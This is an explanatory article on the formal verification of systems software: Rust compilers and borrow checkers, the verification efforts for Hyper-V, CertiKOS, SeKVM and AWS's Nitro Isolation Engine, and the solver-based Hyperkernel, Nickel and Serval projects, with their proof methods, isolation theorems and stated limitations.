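*RustCompCert* describes an unfinished compiler intended to close both gaps. An unverified parser reads the Rust source, a verified front end translates it into a form of C, and CompCert compiles that C. The compiler accepts only a subset of Rust, without concurrency, closures or traits (Rust's way of writing code that works for many types). Most existing Rust programs need at least one of these.

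Work on the borrow checker has gone further. *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2026) proves that any program accepted by its version of Polonius never follows an invalid reference. Polonius is an experimental algorithm that should eventually replace rustc's current one. An AI agent guided by humans wrote the Rocq proofs from about 100 pages of paper proofs. The result applies to a separate implementation, which the researchers tested against rustc's, and excludes unsafe Rust, which lets programmers bypass the checker. Kernels and hypervisors need unsafe Rust to edit page tables and control devices.

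A tool can also interpret Rust incorrectly, even if the compiler works perfectly. *Corten* (Farka, Abate and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a formal account of Rust in Rocq that follows the official Rust Reference and stays close to the code programmers write.

Sewell and colleagues thought that translation validation could work for other languages similar to C. Rust would be difficult because its programs routinely take references to local variables, while their decompiler relies on a rule in seL4's C code that forbids taking the address of a local variable. They wrote that without this rule, the decompiler's method of separating the stack from other memory would quickly fail.

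## How were CertiKOS, SeKVM and Hyper-V verified?

The seL4 proofs cover about 10,000 lines of C running on one core. Servers have many cores, and their hypervisors are often much larger. Three projects tried to close this gap. Microsoft and several German partners annotated the existing code of Hyper-V, a commercial hypervisor, and verified part of it. Researchers at Yale wrote a new multicore kernel, CertiKOS, as a stack of layers and proved that the whole kernel meets its specification. A group at Columbia moved the security-critical parts of KVM into a small core, verified that core, and named the result SeKVM. Of the three, only SeKVM has a theorem that virtual machines on a multicore computer cannot read or change each other's data.

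### Hyper-V: annotating a finished product

The Hyper-V work ran from 2007 to 2010 as part of the Verisoft XT research project. *VCC* (Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues, 2009) gives the hypervisor's size as about 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly, while Microsoft Research's *VCC* page gives a total of about 60,000 lines. Hyper-V's developers had not written it with proofs in mind.

The verifier, VCC, reads annotated C code, turns each function into logical formulas and passes them to the SMT solver Z3. The annotations are macros that the preprocessor can strip out, so an ordinary compiler can still compile the original program. Some annotations state what a function requires and guarantees. Others declare *ghost state*, variables that exist only for the proof. For example, if the program stores partitions in a linked list, a ghost variable can hold the same partitions as a mathematical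 set, which is easier to reason about. VCC rejects any code that lets ghost state influence the real program.

VCC checks each function separately, but another thread may change shared data while the function is running. Suppose thread X looks up virtual machine 3 in a table in order to send it a signal, and thread Y destroys that machine at the same moment. X could then write to memory that now holds something else. An ordinary invariant, such as "every entry is empty or points to a virtual machine", doesn't help, because the table satisfies it both before and after Y's change. VCC therefore also allows *two-state invariants*, which compare the states before and after a step. In simplified form, the one for this table is:

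> For every i, entry i stays the same, or it was empty before, or the virtual machine it pointed to was already open.

"Open" means that a thread has suspended the object's guarantees, for instance to dismantle it. X can prevent this with a *claim*, a ghost object that works like a reservation. VCC counts the claims on each object and rejects code that could open an object while the count is above zero. It checks X's function like this:

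1. The function's contract requires X to arrive with a claim on machine 3.
2. Just before X touches shared data, VCC discards everything it knew about that data, since other threads may have changed it.
3. VCC keeps what the claim guarantees. Machine 3 is not open, so entry 3 still points to it.
4. X sets the signal bit with a single atomic instruction, and ghost code records the change.
5. VCC checks this step against the two-state invariants of the objects that changed.

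VCC only needs to check the invariants of the objects that a write changes, because it has already rejected any invariant that a legal change to another object could break. Otherwise, it would have to check every invariant in the hypervisor after each write.

### How far the Hyper-V proofs got

Between November 2008 and June 2009, the team added about 13,500 lines of annotations and verified about 350 functions, bringing the verified share to roughly 20% of the code. By then, fourteen engineers were working on the project. A typical check took 25 seconds, but a few took much longer. Cohen and colleagues found that engineers became less productive when a check lasted more than a minute. At that pace, the remaining 80% would have taken more than two more years, even if it had been no harder to verify. The project ended in 2010.

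Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz's 2013 survey, *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification*, reports that the engineers had verified "crucial and tricky portions" of the product. These included 14,000 lines of macro assembly; the 2009 figure for assembly was presumably counted differently. The survey gives no final percentage. Later papers still cite 20%, but that matches the interim count from June 2009 and may repeat it.

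The Hyper-V project also had no overall theorem, even on paper, that the hypervisor makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Nobody had proved that VCC was sound. VCC also assumed that memory behaves as C expects and that every thread has a working stack, although Hyper-V's own C code has to set these up. It could not verify the code that switches threads by changing the stack pointer, and its treatment of interrupts was incomplete.

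The hardware also made verification difficult. Cores on x64 processors keep recent writes in private *store buffers*, so other cores may see those writes late. The team had worked out conditions under which a proof could ignore this delay, but in 2009 VCC did not check them. Processor manuals also leave out details that a hypervisor depends on. The project's own model of 140 instructions filled 300 pages. In *Verisoft XT Semantics Stack*, Baumann (2018) identified the main issue as the lack of a semantic foundation, including models of weak memory, TLBs and C code that an interrupt can stop at any point.

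### CertiKOS: building a kernel in layers

Gu, Shao and colleagues (2016), in *CertiKOS*, started from a design that suited the proofs. Their multicore kernel, mC2, has about 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly. They divided it into *certified abstraction layers*. Each layer consists of a module of code M, an interface L that M runs on, an interface S that M offers to the code above it, and a proof that M does only what S allows. The proof establishes *contextual refinement*:

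> For every program P, each behaviour of P running on M and L is also a behaviour of P running on S alone.

P can be any program, including the module in the next layer up, so the individual proofs combine into one about the whole kernel.

The frame allocator from the first section shows why this helps. On two cores, `alloc` is no longer correct. Both cores could find `free[5]` true before either sets it to false, and both would then hand out frame 5. The usual remedy is a *spinlock*, which makes a core wait in a loop until no other core is using the list. A simplified stack of layers for the allocator looks like this:

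1. The machine is at the bottom. It provides an atomic instruction that reads a counter and adds one to it. The proof records every core's operations on shared memory in a single log, and has to cover every order in which they might occur.
2. The lock module uses two counters, `next` and `serving`. To acquire the lock, a core takes a ticket from `next` and waits until `serving` reaches that number. To release it, the core adds one to `serving`. The proof shows that two cores never hold the lock at once, and that every waiting core gets its turn if each holder eventually releases the lock. (With 32-bit counters the numbers eventually repeat, which is harmless as long as fewer than 2^32 cores are waiting.) The interface above offers `acquire` and `release`, and the counters no longer appear.
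3. The allocator acquires the lock, runs the old `alloc` loop and releases the lock. No other core can change the list in between, so the proof can move the other cores' operations in the log to before `acquire` or after `release` without changing any result. That leaves the single-core program, whose proof took a few lines.
4. The next interface offers allocation as a single step. The module that builds page tables calls it, and the proof of that module mentions neither locks nor lists.

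Suppose frames 5 and 6 are free and cores A and B each request one. The bottom log might contain these events: A takes ticket 0, B takes ticket 1, A finds frame 5 free, B checks `serving`, A marks frame 5 as taken, A releases the lock, and so on. The top log for the same run has only two events, A getting frame 5 and then B getting frame 6. An engineer could replace the ticket lock with a faster one and keep the allocator's proof, provided the new lock meets the same interface.

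The proof also deals with one core at a time. It assumes that the other cores follow certain rules, such as never writing to the list without the lock, and then shows that each core follows the rules the others rely on.

The team compiled the layers with an extended version of CompCert, so the proof covers the x86 assembly. The Columbia group later put the effort of verifying the 6,500 lines at three person-years, compared with 11 for the seL4-specific part of the 2009 proof. But CertiKOS built on CompCert, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the two methods.

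The CertiKOS security theorem is a noninterference result for mCertiKOS, an earlier, single-core version that does not support virtual machines. mC2 supports virtual machines and has a proof of functional correctness, but no proof that it keeps one guest's data from another. As the `pick_A` example showed, functional correctness alone doesn't imply secrecy. No single version of CertiKOS therefore offers several cores, virtual machines and an isolation theorem.

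### SeKVM: verifying a core inside KVM

KVM and the Linux kernel it belongs to have more than two million lines of code. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues proposed *microverification*, which means changing a large system slightly so that its security depends on a small part, then verifying only that part. They split KVM for Arm into two parts. KCore has about 3,800 lines and runs at privilege level 2. KServ contains everything else, including the host's Linux kernel, and runs at level 1 as untrusted code.

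KCore controls the stage-two tables, both for the guests and for KServ itself, and it controls the IOMMU. KServ still schedules virtual machines, allocates memory and drives the devices, so SeKVM keeps Linux's drivers and features such as moving a running virtual machine to another computer. When guest G touches an address that has no frame yet, the two parts work together:

1. The processor passes control to KCore, which saves G's registers in its own memory and switches to KServ.
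2. KServ chooses a frame with Linux's ordinary allocator and asks KCore to resume G.
3. KCore checks that the frame belongs to KServ and that no device assigned to KServ or another guest can reach it. If KServ proposes a frame that belongs to another guest, KCore refuses.
4. KCore removes the frame from KServ's table, records G as its owner and adds it to G's table.
5. KCore restores G's registers and resumes it.

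When G gives the frame back, KCore fills it with zeros before KServ can use it again. KServ can make poor choices in step 2, but it can't use them to access a guest's memory.

### What the SeKVM theorem says

The theorem treats KServ and each guest as separate parties, whose private data includes their registers and memory. Like seL4's confidentiality theorem, it compares runs whose starting states look the same to one party. Because it holds for every possible KServ, a proof about a few thousand lines of code establishes a property of the whole of KVM.

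Strict noninterference would rule out ordinary networking, because a guest has to hand its packets to KServ. The theorem therefore lets a guest release three kinds of information:

- pages that the guest explicitly shares with KServ, until it revokes access;
- register values that it exchanges with emulated devices;
- requests to power its virtual processors up or down.

KServ may also reveal which frame it chose, what the frame contained and how it scheduled the guests. In the proof, a *data oracle* replaces each released value with a number that depends only on the reader's own state. If a guest sends different encrypted packets in two runs, KServ reads the same number in both, and any remaining difference in what KServ can observe is a leak. Li and colleagues assume that guests encrypt the data they send through KServ and do not reveal their secrets.

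This design protects guests from the host, but someone running an agent's code is often more worried about protecting the host from the guest. A malicious guest might find a bug in KServ's disk emulation and take over the host's Linux kernel. The theorem would still protect the private memory and registers of other guests, but not files or passwords stored on the host. An operator who uses SeKVM for agents should therefore keep anything valuable in a separate virtual machine. The theorem also doesn't guarantee availability, since KServ schedules the guests and could leave one waiting forever. Nor does it cover side channels.

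### A page table that is wrong for an instant

Li and colleagues also had to deal with a leak that lasts only while a page table is changing. For example, two functions might each take a lock and map a guest's page to frame 8. One writes 8 into the table, while the other writes 9 and immediately replaces it with 8. Both leave the same table, and the lock keeps other software out, so earlier methods, including the one used for CertiKOS, would accept both as correct.

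But the processor's address-translation hardware reads page tables without taking any lock. If the guest has a second virtual processor running on another core, that processor can use the temporary entry and read frame 9, which may hold another guest's data.

SeKVM's proofs therefore use a stricter form of refinement, in which the code may expose only intermediate values that the specification also exposes. The specification for mapping a page has two visible values, the old entry and the new one. The faulty function fails because it exposes a third. The correct function passes, so later proofs can treat the whole update as a single step, much as CertiKOS's proofs do with allocation.

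The noninterference proofs uncovered five bugs in earlier, unverified versions of SeKVM. In one, KServ could offer a guest a 2-megabyte page, and KCore checked the owner of only the first of the 512 small pages inside it, so KServ might have kept access to the rest. According to the paper, checking the code against its specification did not expose most of the bugs, because the specification was insecure too.

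### Size, speed and trust

The Columbia group spent one person-year modifying KVM and two on the proofs, which have about 32,700 lines of Coq, including specifications. KCore also links to about 10,100 lines from a cryptographic library that other researchers had verified with a different tool. Nobody has formally connected the two sets of proofs. The proofs about KCore's C code are also not connected to those about its assembly code, because no verified compiler existed for multicore Arm programs. The trusted computing base therefore includes an ordinary compiler.

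Basic operations, such as a call from a guest to the hypervisor, took 17% to 28% longer on SeKVM than on unmodified KVM. Real applications showed little difference between the two, and most ran less than 10% slower than on the bare machine. Sending large amounts of network data slowed the most, because the guest's driver has to call KCore to share every packet. The team took these measurements on one eight-core Arm server with Linux 4.18.

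### Memory operations out of order

The 2021 proofs assume *sequential consistency*, which means all cores see memory operations in one common order. Arm processors don't guarantee this. In the allocator, core A could mark frame 5 as taken and then release the lock, and core B could see the release before it sees the mark. B would then hand out frame 5 again.

Lock code prevents this with *barriers*, instructions that restrict how the processor may reorder memory operations. Li and colleagues argue briefly that the proofs also hold on Arm because KCore's code accesses shared data only while holding such a lock. That argument doesn't cover the address-translation hardware, which reads page tables without a lock.

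Later in 2021, the Columbia group addressed this with VRM, a framework that sets conditions on how a kernel uses locks, barriers and page tables. The group proved that if a program meets these conditions, a proof that assumes sequential consistency also holds under Arm's weaker rules. It then showed that several versions of SeKVM meet them. One condition applies to step 4 of the page fault above, where KCore must execute a barrier and clear the old entry from the TLBs after removing a frame from KServ's table. The seL4 proofs assume that this is done.

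### The three projects compared

| | Hyper-V | CertiKOS (mC2) | SeKVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code to verify | 60,000 to 105,000 lines | 6,500 lines | 3,800 lines, plus a cryptographic library |
| Functional correctness | About 20% of the code by June 2009 | Whole kernel | Core only |
| Isolation between virtual machines | No theorem | No theorem | Confidentiality and integrity, with exceptions |
| Concurrency | Threads on several cores | Threads on several cores | Also hardware reading shared page tables |
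| Hardware model | Partial x64 model; store-buffer conditions not enforced | x86, without shared page tables | Arm, later including relaxed memory |
| Compiler | Trusted | Verified down to assembly | Trusted |
| Use | Commercial product | Research kernel | Research prototype |

Hyper-V is the only one of the three that was already a product, but its proofs cover code from 2010 or earlier. Microsoft hoped that its developers would eventually maintain the annotations. Unless they did, the proofs don't cover later versions. Columbia Engineering's *SeKVM* reports that major cloud companies were "already exploring" how to use the system, which falls far short of running customers' machines on it.

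In 2021, Li and colleagues pointed out that seL4's isolation proofs applied only to a 32-bit version without virtualization. The 64-bit Arm proofs of 2026 remove that limitation for a single core, but SeKVM still has the stronger result for several cores sharing one hypervisor.

### Which hypervisor was verified first?

Microsoft's partners were publishing proofs about Hyper-V more than ten years before SeKVM, which Columbia Engineering calls "the first verified commodity hypervisor". Despite its title, *Verifying the Microsoft Hyper-V Hypervisor with VCC* (Leinenbach and Santen, 2009) described work in progress. *Toward the Verification of a Simple Hypervisor* (2011) was more careful and said that Microsoft had used VCC to verify "components" of Hyper-V.

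In the Verisoft XT project, Alkassar and colleagues used VCC to completely verify a "baby hypervisor", a small program for a simplified single-core processor that was not a practical hypervisor. CertiKOS followed in 2016 with a proof of functional correctness for a multicore kernel that could run virtual machines. Among these systems, SeKVM has the best claim to a proof that the data of virtual machines is protected on several cores, covering the code as well as the design.

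Li and colleagues make roughly this narrower claim in their paper, and it seems fair. The university's article goes further, quoting co-author Jason Nieh as saying that a real-world multiprocessor system "has been shown to be mathematically correct and secure". The group proved that KCore is correct and that KServ cannot breach the guests' confidentiality or integrity. It did not prove that the two million lines in KServ are correct, because microverification was meant to avoid that task.

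## What has Amazon proved about the Nitro Isolation Engine?

Amazon has proved that the main operations of the Nitro Isolation Engine meet their specifications and protect each virtual machine's private data. The engine is a small layer of Rust code that separates virtual machines on Amazon's newest servers. Like SeKVM, it is a verified core beneath a larger hypervisor, but it runs in a commercial cloud. The proofs don't yet cover the code that manages devices.

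AWS announced the engine in December 2025. Customers could use it from 10 June 2026, when Amazon released M9g and M9gd, the first virtual machines for rent on its 192-core Graviton5 processor (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut in new M9g and M9gd*). The machines were available in three US regions and Frankfurt, according to Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances*. The engine is always on, so customers don't need a special configuration.

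### What the engine controls

Since 2017, Amazon's Nitro System has handled storage and networking on separate cards, which leaves less work for the hypervisor on the main processor. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, that hypervisor still combined isolation with drivers and business logic, and it had not been designed for verification. For Graviton5, Amazon's engineers put the isolation code in a separate layer beneath the hypervisor and designed that layer for verification from the start.

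The result is a *separation kernel*, Rushby's term for a small component that keeps compartments apart and leaves other decisions to the software around it. The rest of the Nitro Hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, how much memory they get and when they run. But it can no longer access a guest's memory, registers or devices directly and must go through the engine using a *hypercall*, which works like a system call to the layer below.

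Suppose the hypervisor wants to put frame 0x9F at page 5 of guest A's memory. This sketch follows the published design, though the real code may divide the work differently:

1. The hypervisor chooses the frame and makes a hypercall that names A, page 5 and frame 0x9F. The processor switches to the engine.
2. The engine checks that A exists, that both numbers are in range and that nobody owns the frame.
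3. It fills the frame with zeros, which removes any data left by a previous owner.
4. It records A as the owner and writes the frame into A's stage-two table.
5. It returns control to the hypervisor, which can then ask it to run A.

If the frame belongs to guest B, the engine returns an error at step 2, much as SeKVM's KCore would.

### From Rust code to a theorem

Isabelle/HOL has no built-in support for Rust, so the team defined *μRust* ("micro Rust"), a subset large enough for writing the engine. It leaves out features that complicate proofs, such as traits and dynamic dispatch, where the function to call is chosen at run time.

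μRust is a *shallow embedding*, which means that each piece of code stands directly for a mathematical object in Isabelle/HOL. Mulder, Mulligan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCorrode software verification framework for Isabelle/HOL*, describe these objects as computations that can call functions, raise exceptions or pause to hand control to their surroundings. AutoCorrode is the library that contains μRust and the proof tools for it, and Amazon has made it open source.

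Here is the central part of the mapping request in a simplified form, for guest `g`, page `p` and frame `f`:

```rust
if owner[f] != FREE { return Err(InUse); }
owner[f] = g;
table[g][p] = f;
```

The specification of such a function is a contract, written {φ} e {ψ}. It means that if condition φ holds before code e runs, then e finishes properly and condition ψ holds afterwards. A proof of the contract therefore also rules out endless loops, invalid memory accesses and runtime errors.

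The conditions use *separation logic*, which adds an operator ∗ to ordinary logic. The formula φ ∗ R says that memory can be split into two parts that don't overlap, one satisfying φ and the other R. This gives a rule for everything the code leaves alone:

If {φ} e {ψ} holds, then {φ ∗ R} e {ψ ∗ R} holds too.

For example, φ could describe the three places the mapping request changes (the frame, its owner record and one entry in A's table), and R could describe B's memory and table. Engineers then don't have to prove separately that each of B's pages stays the same.

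To prove a contract, AutoCorrode works backwards through the code. Amazon's *Theory Shallow_Separation_Logic.Weakest_Precondition* defines the *weakest precondition* of e, here written WP(e, ψ), as the condition for which

{φ} e {ψ} holds exactly when φ implies WP(e, ψ).

Suppose the mapping code has to preserve the invariant that if a guest's table contains a frame, that guest owns the frame. Working backwards gives:

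1. Before the last line, `g` must own `f`, because the line puts `f` into `g`'s table.
2. The middle line makes `g` the owner. This would break the invariant if another guest's table contained `f`, so before this line no other table may contain it.
3. The first line lets the code continue only if `f` is free. If another guest's table contained `f`, the invariant says that guest would own it, so `f` would not be free. The invariant at the start is therefore enough.

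Without the first line, the proof would fail at step 3. The code would still need `f` to be absent from every other table, but the hypervisor could choose any frame.

Even with that line, the printed code would not pass a total-correctness proof. The hypervisor could supply a frame number beyond the end of `owner`, which would cause a runtime error in Rust. Either the function needs the range checks from step 2 of the request, or its contract must require callers to pass valid frame numbers.

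Real contracts are much longer. Amazon Science shows one for a guest's request to turn on a virtual processor. A processor that tries to turn itself on is already on, so the engine returns the error `AlreadyOn` and changes nothing else. The formula for this case alone is long because it also records that several earlier checks succeeded.

AWS gave the size of the models and proofs as about 260,000 lines in December 2025. By June 2026 they had grown to 330,000.

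### Locks and barriers

The three lines above need the same protection from other cores as the frame allocator in CertiKOS. The engine protects them with ticket locks and other mutexes (locks that only one core can hold at a time). It also uses *rendezvous barriers*, which make each core wait until the others have reached the same point. These differ from the memory barriers that SeKVM needs on Arm.

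The team verified these parts with Iris and Verus. Iris is a separation logic for concurrent programs, built in Rocq. Verus checks Rust code against a specification, mostly automatically, with an SMT solver. It uses "linear ghost types", which apply Rust's ownership rules to ghost variables like those in VCC (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023, *Verus*). For example, a ghost variable can represent permission to write to `owner`. Since the program can't copy the variable, two cores can't both have that permission. Parno's post *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (2026) also lists key components of the engine among Amazon's uses of the tool.

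The three tools' results have to fit together, because the Isabelle proof relies on lock behaviour that the Iris and Verus proofs must establish. Amazon Science left its explanation of concurrent code for a future post, so its June overview doesn't show how the team connected the proofs. The overview also doesn't explain how the proofs handle Arm's reordering of memory operations, for which the SeKVM group needed a separate framework.

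### The theorems

The functional correctness theorem says that each verified operation satisfies its contract.

For the security theorems, the team wrote a more abstract specification in which each hypercall is a single step, and connected it to the contracts by refinement. Refinement can introduce a leak when a specification leaves choices open, as the `pick_A` example showed. The overview doesn't explain how the team ruled this out.

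Integrity says, in simplified form:

> If an operation modifies one virtual machine, the private state of every other virtual machine stays the same.

Confidentiality compares two states:

> If two states look the same to an observer before a step, they still look the same afterwards, except for differences that come from permitted releases of information.

The theorem rules out leaks through reused memory, which step 3 of the mapping request prevents by writing zeros. Two states might differ only in a password that guest B left in frame 0x9F before it shut down. Guest A can't see the frame, so the states look the same to A. If the engine gave A the frame without clearing it, A would read a different password in each state, and the theorem would be false. Because the engine clears the frame first, A reads zeros in both states.

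The permitted releases are declassified flows, as in SeKVM. Neither the AWS notice nor the 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues lists them, but the system must have some to work. For instance, the hypervisor schedules virtual processors, so it presumably has to track when a guest turns one on or off. It probably also reads some register values when a guest uses an emulated device. Anyone relying on the theorem needs the exact list, because a broadly worded exception could permit serious leaks. An operator could look for the list in the white paper that Amazon published on the engine in 2026.

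As with SeKVM, none of the theorems promises a guest any processor time.

### How much of the engine the proofs cover

In December 2025, AWS wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the post that accompanied the June 2026 release, limited the coverage to hypercalls for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues give the most detailed list:

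| Part of the engine | Covered by the Isabelle/HOL proofs in mid-2026? |
|---|---|
| Core hypercalls for managing virtual machines | Yes |
| Turning a guest's virtual processors on and off | Yes |
| Utility hypercalls | Various ones |
| Handling of aborts | A subset |
| Management of PCI devices | Not yet |
| Virtual interrupt controller | Not yet |

An *abort* happens, for example, when a guest uses an address that has no mapping. PCI is the standard connection for network cards, disks and other devices.

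The December claim was too broad if "all operations" meant everything the engine can do, but it may have meant all the operations that the team had specified. Chong and colleagues also use the phrase "for all operations" and then list parts that the proof leaves out. Amazon probably did not withdraw any proofs, since the development grew by about 70,000 lines between the two announcements.

The unverified parts matter because they run in the same privileged layer. Saidi says the assurance applies to any sequence of events covered by the verification. Suppose a sequence contains ten verified hypercalls and one unverified request to attach a device. If that request mistakenly gives the device access to B's memory, the device can overwrite B's data despite the proofs about the ten hypercalls. Rust's memory safety prevents some faults in unverified code, but the compiler doesn't check whether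 a device is assigned to the right guest.

Amazon has verified much of the Nitro Isolation Engine, the component of the hypervisor that enforces isolation. The rest of the hypervisor has no such proof, but it doesn't need one for confidentiality or integrity, provided the engine checks every request correctly. Saidi's description of Nitro as "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor" is therefore broader than what Amazon has proved.

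### What the proofs assume

Saidi says the proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and refers readers to the white paper for details. Because they assume a correct compiler, the proofs cover only the source code and have no equivalent of seL4's binary check on 32-bit Arm. They also depend on μRust giving each piece of code the same meaning as real Rust.

The proof relies on a formal specification of Graviton5's architecture, according to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*. The specification could contain errors, or the chip could depart from it. Isabelle can turn some specifications into programs, and the team used this feature to test conformance, presumably by comparing the programs' results with the real system's.

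The engine also depends on firmware to load the right version and start it in the state that the proof assumes. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how separate hardware, the Nitro Controller, checks system software when a server starts. If the controller finds changes, AWS takes the server out of service. The document adds that boot code must be correct, which a check for changes can't establish.

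Devices have to be trusted for two reasons. The Nitro cards that handle storage and networking have their own hardware and software, which are outside the engine. The engine is supposed to limit what devices can reach, but its PCI code is among the parts that don't yet have an Isabelle proof.

### Who has checked the work?

Outsiders can download AutoCorrode and examine μRust and the proof tools, but the download doesn't include the engine's source code or the proofs about it. In June 2026, Saidi wrote that Amazon planned to make both available to third parties for independent review. He gave no date, and no outside review seems to have appeared since.

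Some researchers have seen parts of the work. A 2026 tutorial at PLDI, a programming languages conference, included proof exercises based on the engine. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, and Bryan Parno, one of Verus's developers, helped write the conference abstract. They are well qualified to judge the proofs, but they aren't independent reviewers because they are members of the team.

In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026), Wilson, an Amazon vice president, describes the white paper as open for public review. The only outside review he lists is from 2023, about three years before the engine's release. In that review, the security company NCC Group examined claims about Nitro's administrative interfaces and the processes for developing and deploying its software.

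A reviewer with the proof files could repeat the check quickly. Amazon Science reports that Isabelle checked the quarter-million-line version in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Reading the definitions would take much longer, because the reviewer would have to decide whether the processor model is realistic, whether μRust matches Rust and whether the permitted releases are narrow enough. They would also need the source code to confirm that the proof is about the program Amazon runs. Anyone can already review seL4 this way, because its code and proofs are public.

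## How much of a kernel proof can be automated?

An SMT solver can do nearly all the proof work for a small kernel if every kernel call takes a limited number of steps and only one core runs the kernel. In 2026, AI agents wrote the proof of a kernel that meets neither condition. In both cases, people still had to decide what to prove.

For comparison, seL4's hand-written proof took 11 person-years of kernel-specific work and has more than 20 lines for each line of C.

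### Hyperkernel: a kernel designed for the solver

In *Hyperkernel*, Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017) redesigned the interface of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, so that Z3 could find all the proof steps. They call this *push-button verification*.

Loops were the main obstacle. Hyperkernel's verifier unrolls them, as Kani does, so each loop needs a small limit on its iterations. Hyperkernel therefore has a *finite interface*, in which the number of steps in a system call doesn't depend on how many files or pages the system has.

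One call that had to change was `dup`, which duplicates a *file descriptor*, the number a process uses to refer to an open file. The standard call `dup(old)` creates another descriptor for the same file and gives it the lowest unused number. The kernel has to search for that number, which can take longer in a larger descriptor table. In Hyperkernel, the program picks the number and calls `dup(old, new)`, so the kernel only has to check that `new` is unused.

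Let p be the running process, T(p, d) the file that its descriptor d refers to, and N(f) the number of descriptors that refer to file f. In simplified form, the verification works like this:

1. The developers write a specification in Python. The call is valid if both numbers are in range, `old` refers to an open file and `new` is unused. After a valid call, T′(p, new) = f and N′(f) = N(f) + 1, where f = T(p, old). An invalid call changes nothing.
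2. The verifier runs the kernel's code with symbols in place of numbers and follows every branch. If the code stores the count for file f in a field c(f), the correct result is c′(f) = c(f) + 1.
3. The developers state when a memory state m represents an abstract state s, written s ~ m. Among other things, this requires c(f) = N(f) for every file.
4. The verifier combines these into one formula, in which Inv is an invariant of the kernel's memory:

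   > For all s, m and arguments: if Inv(m) and s ~ m, then Inv(m′) and s′ ~ m′.

5. Z3 searches for values that make the formula false.

If the programmer forgot to increase the count, then c′(f) = c(f), and Z3 looks for a state in which c(f) = N(f) but c(f) ≠ N(f) + 1. Any state that allows a valid call meets both conditions. The paper gives an example in which process 32 has a file open as descriptor 1 and calls `dup(1, 0)`. If the code does increase the count, a counterexample would require c(f) = N(f) and c(f) + 1 ≠ N(f) + 1, which is impossible. A count that is too low could lead the kernel to reuse a file's slot while a descriptor still refers to it.

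The specification can be wrong too, so the developers wrote a second, shorter one with properties that every call must preserve. For example, N(f) must equal the actual number of descriptors for f, and a process can write only to its own pages. Checking these properties exposed three bugs in the first specification. In one, both the specification and the code let a process reclaim the pages of an IOMMU table that a device entry still pointed to.

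Z3 checks all 50 system calls and other entry points in about 15 minutes on eight cores. Raising the maximum number of pages a hundredfold did not noticeably change that time. The kernel has about 7,400 lines, and its specifications and invariants add only about 1,300. Several researchers worked on the project for about a year, mostly trying out designs. By the end, one of them could verify a new system call within an hour.

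The finite interface rules out some ordinary Unix calls, such as `fork`, which copies a whole process and so takes an amount of work that depends on the process's size. On Hyperkernel, an unverified library implements `fork` through many small kernel calls, and a bug in the library can harm only the process that uses it. The kernel also lacks threads and shared pages, and it runs on one core with interrupts switched off. The proofs cover the intermediate code that the LLVM compiler produces, but not the final binary, the boot code or the assembly.

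On the seL4 mailing list, Gernot Heiser (2018) called the result impressive but Hyperkernel "a toy system", and wrote that the approach would not work for seL4. Heiser had overseen the paper's revision for the conference, but he is also a leader of seL4. "Toy" may be harsh for a kernel that could run a web server. But he is right about seL4, as Nelson and colleagues also say, because revoking a capability there can require a loop with no fixed limit.

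### Nickel: leaks in the design of an interface

Hyperkernel keeps processes out of each other's memory, but they may still be able to signal each other through system calls. *Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to noninterference. Developers state which parties may influence which others, and Z3 checks a version of Rushby's unwinding conditions for each call. A separate refinement check extends the result to the code. Nickel avoids the `pick_A` problem by requiring deterministic specifications.

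If an interface leaks by design, no implementation can make it secure. Suppose a kernel numbers new processes in order. B creates one and gets number 3, then A creates x more. When B creates another, it gets x + 4 and learns x, just as A learned from the shared counter in the two-guest machine. Giving each process its own range of numbers closes this channel. Error messages can also leak. If a call returns one error for a free page and another for a page that belongs to someone else, any process can find out whether that page is in use.

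The group applied Nickel to three systems:

| System | Calls | Specification and proof work, one person | Solving time on four cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiStar, a new kernel that tracks information with labels | 46 | 6 weeks | 72 minutes |
| NiKOS, a small kernel modelled on mCertiKOS | 7 | 2 weeks | 7 seconds |
| ARINC 653, a communication interface for aircraft systems | 14 | 1 week | 8 seconds |

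For ARINC 653, the group checked only the specification, and Nickel found three covert channels that other researchers had already reported. The group also tested Nickel by giving NiStar an ordinary scheduler that runs processes in turn. Nickel rejected it because a process could make another process wait longer between turns by creating many child processes.

Most of the effort went into working out which parts of the system's state each party can observe. A mistake in this step may make the proof fail, but it can't make an insecure system pass. An insecure system can pass if the policy is wrong, so people have to check the policy carefully. The policies for these systems are only 14 to 33 lines long.

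Nickel doesn't handle concurrency, and it can't detect leaks through physical timing.

### Serval: from interpreter to verifier

The Hyperkernel verifier couldn't handle assembly code. *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2019) describes an easier way to support new kinds of code. A developer writes an *interpreter*, an ordinary program that carries out machine instructions one by one. The language Rosette can then run the interpreter with symbols in place of numbers, which turns it into a verifier.

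One of their examples is a program that works out the sign of the number in register a0:

```text
0: a1 = 1 if a0 < 0, otherwise 0
1: go to 4 if a1 is not 0
2: a0 = 1 if a0 > 0, otherwise 0
3: stop
4: a0 = -1
5: stop
```

If a0 starts as 42, the interpreter ends with a0 = 1. If a0 starts as a symbol X, Rosette follows both branches and ends with a formula for a0, which is −1 if X < 0, 1 if X > 0, and 0 otherwise. Z3 can compare this formula with a specification for every possible X.

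After line 1, the next instruction is line 4 if X < 0 and line 2 otherwise. Serval handles these two cases separately. If the verifier kept the line number as a single symbolic value, it would consider every instruction in the program at each step. Without shortcuts of this kind, the proofs for the real systems below didn't finish within two hours.

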